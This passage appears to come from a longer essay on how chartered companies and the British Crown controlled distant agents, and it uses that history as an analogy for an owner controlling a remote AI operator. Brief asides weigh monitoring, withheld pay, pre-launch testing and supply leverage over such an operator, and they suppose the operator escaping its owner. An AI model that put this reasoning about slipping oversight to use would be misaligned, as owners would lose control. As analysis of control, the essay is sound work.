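Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job design and the benefits of private trade*, add that such freedom can improve recruitment. In their model, discretion strengthens the incentives of people who care about their reputation and helps keep out those with little ability. A bad trader gains little from permission to trade, and so has no reason to cross the world for £5 a year. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu also apply the model to American university professors.

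Bonds had a weakness because each was a fixed sum that a successful private trader could earn back. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, had to sign a bond for hundreds of pounds and swear an oath against trading in the company's goods. As for how well people kept that oath, Barlow wrote, "let their own consciences be the judge".

The threat of dismissal was weaker in practice than in the rules, because the directors had favourites and private interests. Mentz quotes a letter of 1726 in which Edward Harrison, a director who had made his fortune by private trade, told a man in India that "in strictness I ought not to know" about the man's breaches of contract. Directors also gave posts to friends and relatives. Thomas Pitt, the governor of Madras, complained in 1703 that he had three times as many clerks and merchants as he needed, and that some were so unruly their friends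 must have been glad to get rid of them.

The company recovered part of its residual loss from its employees' private trade by taxing that trade. It charged 5% customs on goods entering Madras, which raised just under 20,000 pagodas (gold coins of southern India) in 1706 and about 30,000 a year in the 1730s.

Spare computing time might be to an AI operator what private trade was to the Company's servants, but nobody has shown that an AI system would give up an opportunity in order to keep that computing time.

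### Whether the disobedience paid

Private trade may have been more than a tolerable agency cost that kept employees from stealing. Erikson and Bearman argue that the captains' disobedience also helped the company grow. They mapped the company's trade as a network of ports joined by voyages, then removed the private-trade voyages. Without them, the network splits into two unconnected parts in 1712, 1720 and 1728. Removing any voyages thins a network, so they also removed the same number of ordinary voyages to the same destinations, which did less damage. Simulations with randomly chosen voyages gave the same result. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that later became part of the company's trade.

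The captains sailed wherever they could profit personally, and their voyages linked markets that the directors knew little about. News of prices and goods spread along the same routes. An owner that enforces its instructions perfectly gets only what it thought to ask for, which is a disadvantage when the operator knows much more about the site.

In a later book, *Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, Erikson traces the company's success to an "innovative policy" of letting employees pursue their own commercial interests. This gives the directors more credit than the earlier article, in which Erikson and Bearman called the captains' trade malfeasance and its benefits unintended. They also pointed out that the company's letters were full of complaints about late ships. The directors seem to have approved of private trade but objected to the delays, and they had not foreseen the results. On that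 reading, the two accounts are consistent.

It's also unclear how much the shareholders gained, since a well-connected network isn't necessarily profitable. Figures that Bogart takes from the historian Jan de Vries put the English share of European shipping tonnage bound for East Asia at 22.6% in the 1680s and 15.6% in the 1730s, when private trade was flourishing. By the 1780s, after the directors had regained control of the captains, it was 33.9%. Erikson and Bearman could reply that the company was then profiting from connections the captains had made. Bogart's explanation is that English politics became more stable and the Crown threatened the company's monopoly less often. Private trade probably helped the company to expand, but these figures make it hard to believe that disobedience was the main reason for its success.

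### The post at Tonkin

A trading post could also do badly even if no one stole a ship. From 1672 to 1697 the company kept a small post in Tonkin, now northern Vietnam. Such posts were called "factories", although they manufactured nothing, and their merchants were called "factors". The directors hoped to exchange Tonkinese silk for Japanese silver, but Japan refused to admit English traders, so the post lost its main purpose almost at once.

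*Overseas management in the English East India Company* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2022) uses surviving letters and records to study how London tried to manage the post at Tonkin. The post reported both to the directors and to a regional council at Bantam, on Java, which gave the directors a second source of information, like the second satellite that the asteroid company might pay for. But the council had interests of its own. According to *The Role of Tonkin and Taiwan in the English East India Company's East Asian Strategy* (Tran, 2024), Henry Dacres, the head of Bantam, had quarrelled with William Gyfford, the head of Tonkin, and didn't want Tonkin to become more important than Bantam. In 1674 Dacres advised London to close Tonkin because of its debts.

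This may have been sound business advice, spite, or both, and the directors had no good way to tell. They kept the post open and sent it £19,775 in 1676, 35,000 Spanish dollars in 1677 and £40,000 in 1678. The silk turned out not to meet London buyers' standards.

The Bantam post closed in 1682, and Madras took over supervision of the Tonkin post in 1685. London made Madras stop interfering after 1686, but that didn't solve the problem because the staff at Tonkin were badly suited to their work. Tran and colleagues found that officials treated the post almost as a "personal fiefdom". They blame unprofessional staff and weak control from a distance. Differences in law and culture mattered less, since the English quickly formed close ties with the local elite.

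The Company in London had plenty of paperwork throughout. Farrington's *A New Source for Chinese Trade to Japan in the Seventeenth Century* describes a diary of the post's business, written by the people whose conduct was in question, that runs from June 1672 to November 1697 and reached London as ten successive books.

The directors kept control of money and shipping. China opened its ports to foreigners in 1684, so the company could buy Chinese goods directly and no longer needed Tonkin. No company ship sailed between London and Tonkin from 1688 to 1697, and then the company closed the post. It had kept title for 25 years and could end the business when it chose, but it had little control over how the staff ran the post while it was open.

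Employees in the region also opened a post in Siam without permission and kept it going until 1685, partly for their private trade. The post resembles the second site that the Denver company's operator sends ice to.

### Conquest without instructions

In Bengal the company's employees had an army. The nawab, who ruled the province nominally on behalf of the Mughal emperor, captured Calcutta in June 1756. Robert Clive, a company clerk turned soldier, retook it in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey on 23 June. Even with fast ships in both directions, instructions from London about the loss of Calcutta could barely have arrived before the battle. Company employees in India therefore decided for themselves to replace the ruler of Bengal.

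Clive put a new nawab on the throne and accepted gifts worth about £234,000. He later received the rent the company owed for land around Calcutta, about £27,000 a year, which made him his employer's landlord. The directors stopped paying in 1763, and Clive sued. They gave way in 1764 because they needed him to return to Bengal as governor.

The directors had no more success with other employees. A ban on large gifts reached Calcutta within the usual time, in January 1765, but the governing council ignored it and put off signing. The nawab died in February, and councillors took more than £100,000 in gifts when his successor came to the throne. They signed the ban after Clive arrived in May.

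In August 1765 the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where some 20 million people lived. The news reached London the following April. Shareholders voted to raise their dividend from 6% to 10% and then to 12.5%, although Parliament blocked the second increase. Ministers demanded £400,000 a year for the state. The shareholders and the government, the two levels above the company's employees, were thus collecting money from Bengal before either had worked out how to govern it.

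The taxes brought in less than the company expected, and the army cost more. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps several million people, while the company kept collecting taxes. Employees were also sending their private fortunes home through the company. They paid cash into its treasury in Calcutta and received bills that the directors had to pay in London. The directors tried to limit these bills, but officials in Calcutta issued more than a million pounds' worth. When a banking panic hit London in 1772, the company ran out of cash and asked the government for a loan.

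For most of its history, the company had supplied money to the state. According to Bogart, James I demanded £20,000 from it in 1620, and Charles I took £63,283 worth of its pepper on credit in 1641 and never paid for much of it. Now that the company needed the state's money, Parliament could set conditions.

### How Parliament took control

In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and limited its dividend to 6% until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of Bengal and set up a supreme court in Calcutta. It also required the directors to show ministers the letters they received about Indian government and revenue. Warren Hastings, already governor of Bengal, became the first governor-general. The new councillors from Britain arrived in October 1774, sixteen months after the act, and immediately began to outvote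 him.

Removing Hastings was much harder. His agent in London offered the directors his resignation in 1776, and they accepted. When the news reached Calcutta in June 1777, Hastings denied having resigned and one of the councillors claimed his office. The judges of the new supreme court sided with Hastings. In 1782 the House of Commons called for his recall and the directors agreed, but the shareholders overruled them. Distance partly explains the first failure but not the second. The people entitled to give orders disagreed with each other, so Hastings stayed in office until he resigned and sailed home in 1785.

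Parliament dealt with that disagreement in the India Act of 1784. The act created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other members of the king's council, with power to supervise the company's civil and military government and its revenues. Board members could read and rewrite the directors' letters to India. Shareholders could no longer overturn decisions the board had approved, and the Crown could recall any official. Letters still took as long to arrive, but the orders in them now came from a single authority in London.

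Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, then changed the employees' incentives by barring tax collectors from private trade and paying them 1,500 rupees a month plus a commission. This follows the same reasoning as Hejeebu's argument, though it may look like a refutation. A salary of £5 or £40 gave employees little to lose, whereas Cornwallis's salaries made the post itself worth keeping. By then the company could use Bengal's taxes to pay them.

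Punishment through Parliament was slower. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787 for abuses that included his demands for money from the ruler of Benares. His trial before the House of Lords began in 1788 and ended with his acquittal in 1795, fourteen years after those demands. The company later gave him a pension. His defence cost him about £70,000, which gave future governors some reason to worry, but they could give little weight to a verdict that might come so many years later.

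Lesser officials faced a more credible threat. Choi (2016), in *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858*, an undergraduate thesis based on company correspondence, finds that the directors sometimes pursued offenders even when the case cost more than they could recover. An owner known to do this is less likely to be seen as bluffing. After a merchant ship ran aground on the Persian coast in 1843, its captain reported that local people had robbed it. The company spent a year and employed naval commanders to find out whether the captain had stolen the goods himself. Choi also argues that misconduct was politically useful because it gave the Crown a reason to extend its supervision.

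| Step | Legal title | Operational control | Time for London to learn or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plassey, 1757 | The nawab ruled Bengal under the emperor | Clive and the company's army | At least six months to learn |
| Tax grant, 1765 | The company held the right to tax, under the emperor | Clive and the Calcutta council | Eight months to learn, eight years to pass the Regulating Act |
| Regulating Act, 1773 | The company kept the tax right, though the Commons resolved that conquests belonged to the state | A divided council in Calcutta | Sixteen months to get new councillors there |
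| India Act, 1784 | The company kept its trade and its tax right | The governor-general, under policy set by the Board of Control | Nineteen years after the tax grant |
| Crown rule, 1858 | The Crown | The Crown's officials | A century after Plassey |

### Did the company escape its owners?

The company's shareholders mostly kept their financial claim on it, although people who cite the company as a warning often say that it escaped its owners. In the 1770s the stock fell sharply and the company cut its dividend, but the shareholders kept their shares and continued to receive payments. Parliament ended the company's monopoly in India in 1813 and in China in 1833. After 1833 the shareholders received a guaranteed 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes, and in 1874 the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock.

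The shareholders lost their say in what the company did. Between 1757 and 1784, the directors' orders on war, gifts and bills often had little effect in Bengal. When London finally regained control, it went to ministers, and the shareholders never got their old powers back. For the state, "escape" is a better description, but only between the conquest and the India Act. Parliament had never governed Bengal, so it was gaining control of something the company's employees had built without its approval.

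It did this without sending an army against them. The company needed the loan and Parliament's renewal of its charter, and its employees needed to get their money to England, where most hoped to spend it. Clive had the opportunity to make himself a ruler in Bengal, but he used his fortune to buy English estates and seats in Parliament, which put him and his money within reach of English courts. The owner of an asteroid factory would have a similar hold over the operator only while the operator had to sell the factory's beams near Earth to pay for replacement chips.

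## How the Dutch East India and Hudson's Bay companies held on to distant employees

Two other chartered companies had to control employees at similar distances. Between them they tried close supervision, pay, penalties, selective recruitment and control of the ships.

Dutch merchants founded the Dutch East India Company (VOC) in 1602, and it later ran its Asian business from Batavia, now Jakarta. The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in England in 1670, bought furs in what is now northern Canada and was tiny by comparison. After twenty years it had one trading post and at most 70 men on Hudson Bay, according to Stephen's *Masters and Servants* (2006).

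### Three years of letters

The Gentlemen XVII, the VOC's board of directors in the Netherlands, gave orders to a governor-general and council in Batavia, who gave orders to the heads of trading posts such as Surat, a port in Mughal India. Fassotte's master's thesis, *Infromation Management Across a Dispersed Geography* (2022), follows the letters between the Netherlands, Batavia and Surat from 1647 to 1650. The directors answered a Batavia letter of December 1645 in August 1646, and Batavia replied to that answer in April 1647. A question and its answer therefore took roughly a year and a half.

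The Dutch East India Company put a lot of work into its correspondence with Asia. Its employees wrote hundreds of pages, and a committee in The Hague read everything that arrived and drafted replies. The correspondence helped with trade. In 1648, for example, the acting head of the company's trading post at Surat knew enough about other markets to stop buying indigo.

The letters did much less to control conduct. In 1646 the directors called private trade a cancer and complained that a whole shipload of private goods had come back to Europe. A year later they noticed absurdly large orders for nails from the warehouses in Asia, which they could explain only by embezzlement. The governor-general, Cornelis van der Lijn, and his council replied that dishonourable men were telling lies. They asked for names and suggested that the directors send two inspectors a year.

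Such exchanges could go on for years. Meanwhile, Van der Lijn drove around Batavia in a carriage with six horses and a cavalry escort. By the time the directors declared him unfit for office in 1650, he had already asked to resign, and he went home rich. The people who wrote the letters had good reason to mislead the directors about their own conduct, though little reason to do so about indigo.

The council in Batavia was open about its most serious disobedience. In October 1647 and again in March 1648, the directors forbade it to blockade Surat without their consent. In August 1648, while the second letter was still at sea, the council sent Arent Barentsz, the former head of the Surat post, to blockade the port with a fleet. It then copied whole passages of his orders into its report to the directors. When they protested, the council answered that they were treating it like a child and might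 as well put yes-men in charge.

The blockade never happened because Barentsz disobeyed too. He had served for more than twenty years and wanted to go home, not fight the Mughal Empire, so he left the port open when he reached Surat. The directors praised him for it. He had been writing to them directly since January 1647, when he warned them that Batavia was considering war, and they had used his letter in their October order. He had also complained to them that Batavia seized his belongings when he left Surat without permission. A few days later, Batavia gave him command of the fleet.

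Barentsz's letters were probably the best monitoring the directors had. The directors received them because he had a quarrel with his superiors in Batavia and a favour to ask in Amsterdam. Even with the letters, if he had obeyed Batavia, the blockade would have begun long before the directors could stop it.

Fassotte concludes that the company's spending on information helped it to trade but did not clearly improve its control over its agents. Fassotte chose these three years because of the crisis at Surat, so they may make the company look worse than usual. But an owner most needs its orders followed during a crisis.

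### Deserters

In a 1996 article on the decay of Dutch control in the East Indies, the sociologist Julia Adams argued, by Fassotte's account, that an owner that has to give its agent an army or a government risks creating a rival owner. Van der Lijn's council behaved very much like a rival owner. Adams also argued that a company loses its hold on employees who can join another network, such as a local ruler's court or the English company.

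In the 1640s, two VOC employees, Daniël van Massouw and Dirk Jaarsvelt, embezzled company money and then converted to Islam. Local governors in Gujarat and Persia protected them, and the company could not put them on trial. Batavia threatened Surat partly to get Van Massouw back, which was an expensive way to pursue one employee. The company could still keep both men from returning to Europe, and they died in Asia, but the prospect of never going home had not been enough to deter them.

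Historians can count desertions more easily than losses of small goods. Wezel and Ruef (2017), in *Agents with Principles*, used the personnel records of more than half a million VOC seafarers from 1700 to 1796 to study what kept men from deserting. Earlier research, such as Hejeebu's on the English company, had emphasised that permission to trade privately could make employees more loyal. Wezel and Ruef asked which other methods helped when employees had opportunities for private trade.

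They found that monitoring reduced desertion when the company regarded private trade as a market activity subordinate to the chain of command. When the company put private trade above the chain of command, social bonds prevented desertion more effectively.

A likely explanation is that monitoring relies on officers who put the company's rules first. Where private business comes before those rules, an officer may be trading himself, with customers and partners among the men he is supposed to watch. A sailor's ties to the people around him don't depend on the officer's honesty. This explanation goes beyond the finding, but it fits the letters from Batavia, where the council responsible for stopping private trade was probably taking part in it.

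Desertion is also a narrow measure of disloyalty. It counts a sailor who leaves his ship in Bengal but not an official who stays in his post and steals, as Van der Lijn did.

### Space on the company's ships

In the eighteenth century the VOC found a way to control senior officials that required less information about them. During the 1740s it opened much of the trade between Asian ports to private merchants, including its own employees, and smuggling followed. *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz 2008) describes how the company's government in Batavia responded in 1752 by banning private ships on the route from India and compensating the heads of its Indian regions with "permitted freight", the right to send some of their own goods on each company ship. *Legal strategies, illegal trade* explains that the VOC limited private trade by goods, quantity or route, and that employees who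 exceeded the limits could be prosecuted in the company's own courts.

Van Eck, an official on the Coromandel Coast in south-east India, had a share in a private ship when the ban came. He switched to the company's ships and later became governor of the coast. In 1758 he sent cloth worth 10,593 rijksdaalders (Dutch silver coins) to Batavia, and by 1761 the figure had risen to 110,198. He did this mostly by buying other people's cargo space, including that of army officers returning from a disastrous expedition to Bengal. The councillors in Batavia laughed when his agent asked them for a larger official allowance.

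Van Eck was greedy but careful to follow the rules. In December 1759 the company reserved guineas, a type of cloth, for itself. The list of reserved goods reached him about six months later, and he stopped sending guineas. The company could check what he loaded because he loaded it onto the company's ships.

Batavia's annual orders for cloth still often went unfilled. Batavia suspected officials of filling their own orders first, while the officials blamed politics and the market. Nierstrasz thinks both explanations were partly true. In 1762 Batavia withdrew permitted freight and said it would reconsider only if the officials filled its orders completely. Three years later a new governor of the coast begged for the privilege back, apparently without success.

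This punished honest officials along with dishonest ones. But Batavia did not have to prove who was at fault or send anyone to India to arrest them. In the loyalty condition, the sanction had a high p and a short T, because it took effect as soon as the officials' chests were refused on the next ship.

The threat worked only while officials had no better way to ship their goods. As English private traders became serious competitors, Batavia opened the route to all VOC subjects from 1771, hoping to keep them on its side. In 1784 a treaty gave English traders free navigation in the Indonesian archipelago. Nierstrasz finds that privileges lost their force as the declining company cut spending on the facilities that made them valuable. When the company was strong, it could also offer better jobs. Its employees preferred to work in Ceylon, which it controlled tightly, because they expected to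 earn more there, even without private trade privileges.

### Wages held back at Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company relied more on contracts. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990), the economic historians Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas disputed the view that slow communication made it impossible to control overseas managers. They argued that the company understood the problem and limited it with employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims. In *Managing the Manager* (1993), they fitted a principal-agent model to the company's records, and their estimates indicated that the company did control its managers.

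*Covenant Servants* (Stephen 2009) reproduces one of the earliest surviving Hudson's Bay Company contracts. John Agnew, a surgeon aged about 19, signed it in May 1776 for three years at £40 a year. He promised to obey the governor on the Bay, not to trade on his own account, and to report anyone who did. If he broke any of these promises, he would lose all the wages the company still owed him and pay another £80, on top of any damages. Men at York Fort had sworn an oath with similar terms on Christmas Eve 1718, including a duty to inform on one another.

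Suppose Agnew had drawn none of his pay by the end of his third year. A breach would then have cost him £120 in wages and the £80 penalty, so V is £200. With an even chance of detection, a delay of one year and a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side of the loyalty condition is 0.5 × 0.95 × 200, or £95, so a bundle of furs worth £50 would not have justified the risk.

The English East India Company had to collect on its employees' bonds, whereas the Hudson's Bay Company would already have been holding £120 of Agnew's £200. News of his offence still had to cross the Atlantic, but the company did not have to find him to get that money. It had less hold over employees at the start of their contracts, when it owed them little.

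Contracts usually ran for three to five years, much longer than most workers in Britain stayed with one master. Long contracts meant fewer passages to pay for, and they kept wages down because a man could bargain only when his contract expired. A man who left early might have to pay his own fare. One labourer who went home in 1755 was charged £5, half a year's pay. Employees understood this and asked for contracts of one or two years.

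The company's control of transport could also work against it. In 1706, during a war with France, a manager on the Bay reported that hardly anyone would stay, because no ship was certain to come. He had to pay what he called "extravigant Wages" to keep a few men. The company kept many of the contracts in London and did not always tell its managers what was in them. In 1682 John Nixon, the governor on the Bay, complained that men claimed their time was up and he had no way to check. Control of the supply ships did not stop all private trade either, since some men shared the proceeds with the captains.

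The Hudson's Bay Company increasingly recruited from the Orkney Islands, north of Scotland. Carlos and Nicholas suggest that hiring Orkneymen may have reduced tensions among men who spent years in cramped posts. *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* also gives a more practical motive. The navy's press gangs had made men scarce in London during the wars with France, and the northern route was safer for ships. Any loyalty the company gained by hiring Orkneymen may therefore have been partly a by-product of the labour shortage.

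### Did good management save the company?

According to Stephen, the Hudson's Bay Company improvised in the same way throughout its first century, relying on experiments and expedients rather than a general theory of personnel. Loyalty grew out of patronage, friendship and the idea of a trading post as a household with a master at its head. In 1692 the company voted George Geyer, its governor at Port Nelson, a gratuity of £100 for agreeing to stay another year in wartime. Employees accepted the language of duty and deference, but they also used it to ask for more money.

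This doesn't refute Carlos and Nicholas, because improvised methods can still work. A comparison with the English East India Company raises a more serious problem. That company permitted a great deal of private trade in Asia, while the Hudson's Bay Company generally prohibited private trade in furs. Directors of both dealt with fraud, embezzlement, drunkenness and idleness, and employees of both mostly acted in their own interests and only sometimes did what London wanted. Yet both companies lasted for centuries while most of their rivals failed. It is hard to credit either company's rules with its survival if such different rules led to the same result.

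Monopoly may have mattered more. Fassotte leans towards this explanation for the VOC, whose profits from it may have covered the cost of unreliable agents.

Survival is therefore poor evidence of whether employees were loyal, though the contracts probably did discourage small-scale cheating. The Hudson's Bay Company also had an easier task than the VOC, because it had far fewer people to watch and a surgeon on the Bay could not desert to a Mughal governor.

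### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Someone on the spot who gains by telling the owner the truth, and officers who enforce the rules | Supervisors who share in the offence |
| Pay | An operator that values future income and fears dismissal | A fortune already made, or a better offer |
| Bonds and withheld wages | Money that the owner holds or can collect, and an operator that wants it | A gain larger than the sum at stake |
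| Social bonds | People whose company or good opinion the operator would lose by leaving | A group that is itself disloyal |
| Recruitment | Candidates whose later conduct the owner can predict | A shortage of candidates, or changes after they arrive |
| Control of shipping | An operator that cannot sell its goods or go home without the owner's ships | A rival carrier, or ships that fail to come |

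Pay and withheld wages would have no effect on an AI operator that had no use for money, but recruitment might work better than it did for the companies. An owner can put software through thousands of simulated emergencies before launch, which the Hudson's Bay Company could not do with its recruits from Orkney. But if the owner sends the same software to twenty sites, any fault the tests missed will be present at all of them.

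Of these methods, control of shipping depends least on the operator's character. Van Eck left the forbidden cloth behind because he wanted to send other goods on the company's next ship, whatever he felt about the company. An owner could have similar leverage over a factory in space by being its only supplier of imported parts.

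## The British Crown and its distant governments, from the Massachusetts charter to the telegraph

The trading companies' methods for controlling their employees all depended on the owners staying in Europe. The shareholders of the Massachusetts Bay Company moved to their colony and took the company with them. The English Crown, which had granted the company its land and powers, was left with a government three thousand miles away and almost nobody in London to dismiss or arrest. Two and a half centuries later, the Crown's ministers could reach many colonial governors by telegraph within days. The Crown therefore tried to control distant officials under both slow and fast communication.

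### A company that moved to its colony

Charles I signed the Massachusetts Bay Company's charter on 4 March 1629. *Corporate America* (Bowie, 2018), a history of American corporations as governments, describes its terms. The shareholders, called freemen, received a strip of New England and the power to govern anyone who lived there. Each year they would elect a governor and a board of assistants, in effect a chairman and directors. In return, the Crown would get a fifth of any gold and silver, and the company could make no law contrary to England's.

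The charter did not require the company to meet in England. John Winthrop, the Puritan lawyer who became its governor, wrote in 1644 that the founders had got such a requirement removed "with much difficulty", but he may have been wrong. The historian Ronald Dale Karr, quoted in History of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts Bay Colony Charter of 1629*, found that several company charters of the time named no meeting place. He thinks the drafter probably copied the Virginia Company's third charter, which omitted the residence rule in that company's earlier charters. Karr also points out that the members began to think of leaving only after the king dismissed Parliament and arrested its leaders in March 1629. His explanation seems more likely than Winthrop's recollection fifteen years later, and if it is right, the Crown lost its hold on the company through a copying oversight.

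In July 1629 the Massachusetts Bay Company considered a proposal to transfer the colony's government to the people who would live there. Supporters argued that "persons of worth & quality" would emigrate only if they could govern themselves. On 26 August Winthrop and other leading members met at Cambridge and agreed to go if the company legally transferred the whole government, along with the charter, to New England. Three days later the company voted for the transfer. In December it agreed on a plan for the emigrants to buy out, over seven years, the shareholders who stayed behind. Winthrop sailed in 1630 with the charter, and the board held its first American meeting on 23 August.

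Until then the company had been organised like the English East India Company, with legal rights in London and operational control overseas. After the move, the same people held the rights and ran the colony. An operator who seizes an asset normally faces a claim from its owner, but the freemen in Massachusetts were the owners, and the shareholders who stayed in England had agreed to sell. The only superior claim was the Crown's power to take the charter back, and nobody had asked the Crown about the move.

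Settlers on Mars could try the same thing by buying out the shareholders on Earth and moving the company's head office to Mars. The shareholders would have been paid, but the government that licensed the settlement would have no directors at home to take to court.

### Judgments that nobody could carry out

The Crown could already close a colonial company with a writ called *quo warranto* ("by what warrant"), which made shareholders prove in court that their charter permitted what they had done. James I used it in 1624 to dissolve the Virginia Company of London, after complaints about how it ran Jamestown. By May 1625 Charles I had declared that Virginia's government would depend directly on him. The company's board, shareholders and charter were all in England.

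The same writ failed against the Massachusetts Bay Company. Two rival claimants to land in New England, Sir Ferdinando Gorges and Captain John Mason, complained to the Privy Council, the king's advisers. In 1634 the council ordered the company to send its charter back, but the company kept it. The attorney general sued in 1635. In May 1637 the court gave judgment by default and ordered officials to seize the charter for the king, but the charter was in Massachusetts and stayed there.

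A letter took two or three months to cross the Atlantic, and the company exploited the delay. In 1638 it answered a demand for its charter by saying that nobody had summoned it to answer the case, and that if the king cast the colonists off, they might set up a new government for their own safety. In 1639 another demand arrived inside a private letter. The company decided not to answer, because officials in London could not prove that the governor had received it. The man who had delivered the letter was asked to keep quiet, and he did.

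Using force would have required a ship. Gorges and Mason built a large one to take them to New England, but it fell apart in 1635, and Mason died later that year. Civil war broke out in England in 1642, and Parliament executed the king in 1649.

The lawsuit changed how the company behaved. In its early years the board often ignored the charter. For example, it held no election of directors in 1631 and kept the charter from the freemen until 1634. Once a breach could give the Crown grounds for cancelling the charter, the company's leaders began to follow it closely, because their land rights and England's protection depended on it. In 1644 a captain with a commission from Parliament seized a royalist ship in Boston harbour. An angry crowd wanted the ship back, but the company let him keep it because denying Parliament's authority would have undermined the charter too. In the loyalty condition,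 V was clearly above zero for these colonists, even though the Crown could not impose the loss.

The company took more liberties while England had no king. It chartered Harvard College in 1650, began minting coins in 1652 and annexed settlements in Maine and New Hampshire. After the monarchy returned, Charles II sent four commissioners in 1664 to hear complaints and appeals against the company. The board hid the charter before they arrived and refused to let them hear an appeal, and the king recalled them in 1666. The Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *Historical Introduction* to the records of this period puts the colony's population at about 20,000 in 1660 and 50,000 by 1690, so the longer the Crown delayed, the larger the colony it had to bring back under control.

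### Nineteen months from judgment to frigate

Edward Randolph, whom the king sent to Boston in 1676, doubted that further letters would achieve anything. He wrote that three frigates off Boston would do more in a week than all the orders of the king and council had done in seven years. The Crown sent no frigates, and Randolph went back as a customs officer. He lost his cases before local juries and collected evidence for a second lawsuit.

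Distance almost made that lawsuit fail as well. The king ordered a new *quo warranto* in June 1683, but the writ expired before Randolph could take it to Boston and return, a journey of about four months. The attorney general then asked the Court of Chancery for a different writ, *scire facias*, which nobody had to deliver overseas. The company had to appear in London or lose the case. Nobody was there to defend the charter when the court cancelled it on 23 October 1684.

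The company carried on governing. According to Bowie, it passed new laws, debated whether they complied with the cancelled charter, and charged a shareholder with contempt for saying in court that the company no longer existed. It held its last election on 12 May 1686. Two days later, on the morning set for the shareholder's trial, Randolph sailed into Boston harbour on a frigate with papers for a royal government. (The Colonial Society of Massachusetts puts the arrival a day later.)

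| Step by the Crown | Response in Massachusetts | Time until a royal government arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Order to return the charter, 1634 | The company kept it | About 52 years |
| Court judgment, May 1637 | The company carried on and denied receiving a summons | 49 years |
| Royal commissioners, 1664 | The board refused to let them hear appeals | 22 years |
| Cancellation of the charter, October 1684 | The company carried on until the frigate came | Nearly 19 months |

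Most of the last delay, the response delay, arose on the English side. The king's commission to the new government, *Joseph Dudley's Commission as President of the Council for New England*, is dated 8 October 1685, 350 days after the judgment, and took another 218 days to reach Boston. An ordinary crossing would account for at most about 90 of those 568 days. Charles II died in the meantime, which probably added to the delay.

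With an annual discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 100 counts as about 8 at the time of the offence if it arrives after 49 years, and about 92 if it arrives after 19 months. Winthrop died in 1649 without facing a penalty.

The colony had prepared to fight in the 1630s, but in 1686 the directors only sent the new government a written protest. The frigate must have influenced their response, though so did trade. The Colonial Society describes wealthy landowners and merchants who wanted good relations with England, partly to join trading networks centred on London. Some of them accepted office under the new government.

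Royal control lasted less than three years. In April 1689, after hearing that William of Orange had invaded England, armed colonists imprisoned the royal governor, Sir Edmund Andros. Many towns wanted the old charter back at once, but the restored leaders were more cautious and promised to hold their places only until orders came from England. A new charter in 1691 made Massachusetts a royal province, which gave the Crown more control than it had before 1684, though it had to accept a charter again.

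### Governors' pay and the telegraph

In the nineteenth century the Colonial Office, the ministry responsible for most of the empire outside India, could dismiss a governor, but it could not easily observe his conduct or quickly correct it. In 1857 a mail ship's 44-day voyage from London to southern Africa was considered an achievement, and at that speed a question and its answer took almost three months. Lasting telegraph cables then reached Canada in 1866, India in 1870 and Australia in 1872.

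*The Agency Problem of Empire*, a working paper Hill presented at a conference in 2010, uses the telegraph cables to test how London restrained its governors. It compares two methods. London could pay governors more than they would earn elsewhere (an efficiency wage), much as Cornwallis had done with tax collectors in Bengal. It could also give local settlers power over domestic policy, which gave them both a reason and the means to watch the governor.

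A governor who misbehaves keeps drawing his salary until London finds out and dismisses him. A cable shortens that period, so he loses more pay if dismissed, and a smaller salary should deter him equally well. If London relied on high pay to deter misconduct, salaries should therefore have fallen when the cable arrived. To test this, Hill collected salaries from the Colonial Office's annual lists for 1864 to 1911 and compared each colony's salaries before and after connection, using 2,581 observations. Ships laid cable along a route, so colonies were usually connected because they were next on the line, and London is unlikely to have connected a colony early because its governor was causing trouble.

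Salaries fell by an average of £34 after telegraph connection, with a standard error of £30. Among full governors the fall was £20, with a standard error of £44. Both falls could easily be chance, and they are tiny compared with average pay in the top rank, which ranged from about £3,100 in the Caribbean to £6,000 in Asia. Hill also found that governors earned less in places where more settlers died of disease. Efficiency wages should be higher in such places, because a man who expects a short career has fewer years of salary to lose. He concludes that London did not rely on pay.

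The telegraph result is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a governor in southern Africa earns £1,000 a year more than he could elsewhere and expects to serve for another ten years. If London needs three months to dismiss him, he loses 9.75 years of the extra pay, or £9,750. If a cable cuts the delay to a few days, he loses almost £10,000. London could then deter him equally well with about £975 a year in extra pay, saving £25 a year. Hill could not reliably detect a change that small with this data, and a ministry might not have bothered to make it.

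The result on disease is stronger evidence, but healthy colonies may also have been larger and richer, and Hill admits that he cannot fully separate an early efficiency wage from extra pay for dangerous postings. His figures measure what London paid its governors, so they don't show whether the governors became more obedient once the cable arrived.

### Settlers as watchdogs

Hill relies on a historical pattern for the second method and runs no statistical test. Under "responsible government", settlers gained control of domestic policy through an elected assembly, while London kept control of foreign policy and a veto it seldom used. Nova Scotia received responsible government in 1848 and Southern Rhodesia, the last territory on Hill's list, in 1923. All 18 territories on the list had many settlers compared with the rest of the empire. The Gold Coast, where few Europeans settled, got nothing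 similar before independence.

Hill argues that settlers who meant to stay wanted stable government, much as London did, and could see what the governor was doing. Traders hoping for a quick fortune would have been worse at monitoring him. London also gave up some control to avoid losing all of it. It often granted more local power after a failed rebellion, such as the one in Canada in 1837, and officials remembered the loss of the American colonies.

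This is plausible, but 11 of the 18 territories gained responsible government before 1860. The salary figures start in 1864, so they can't show whether pay changed in those colonies when the settlers took over. The long-distance cables came even later, so they can't have prompted the change. Hill reaches his conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations, but he sets aside reputation and a shared sense of proper conduct without testing either.

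The settlers also had their own interests. Governors came to favour cheap British loans to their colonies and argued that colonists should not have to help pay for their own defence. Hill thinks London found this preferable to rebellion or independence. The owner of a distant factory could try something similar by giving a neighbouring mine a share of the profits in return for watching the operator, but the neighbour might prefer a private deal with the operator.

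### Faster news from the same governor

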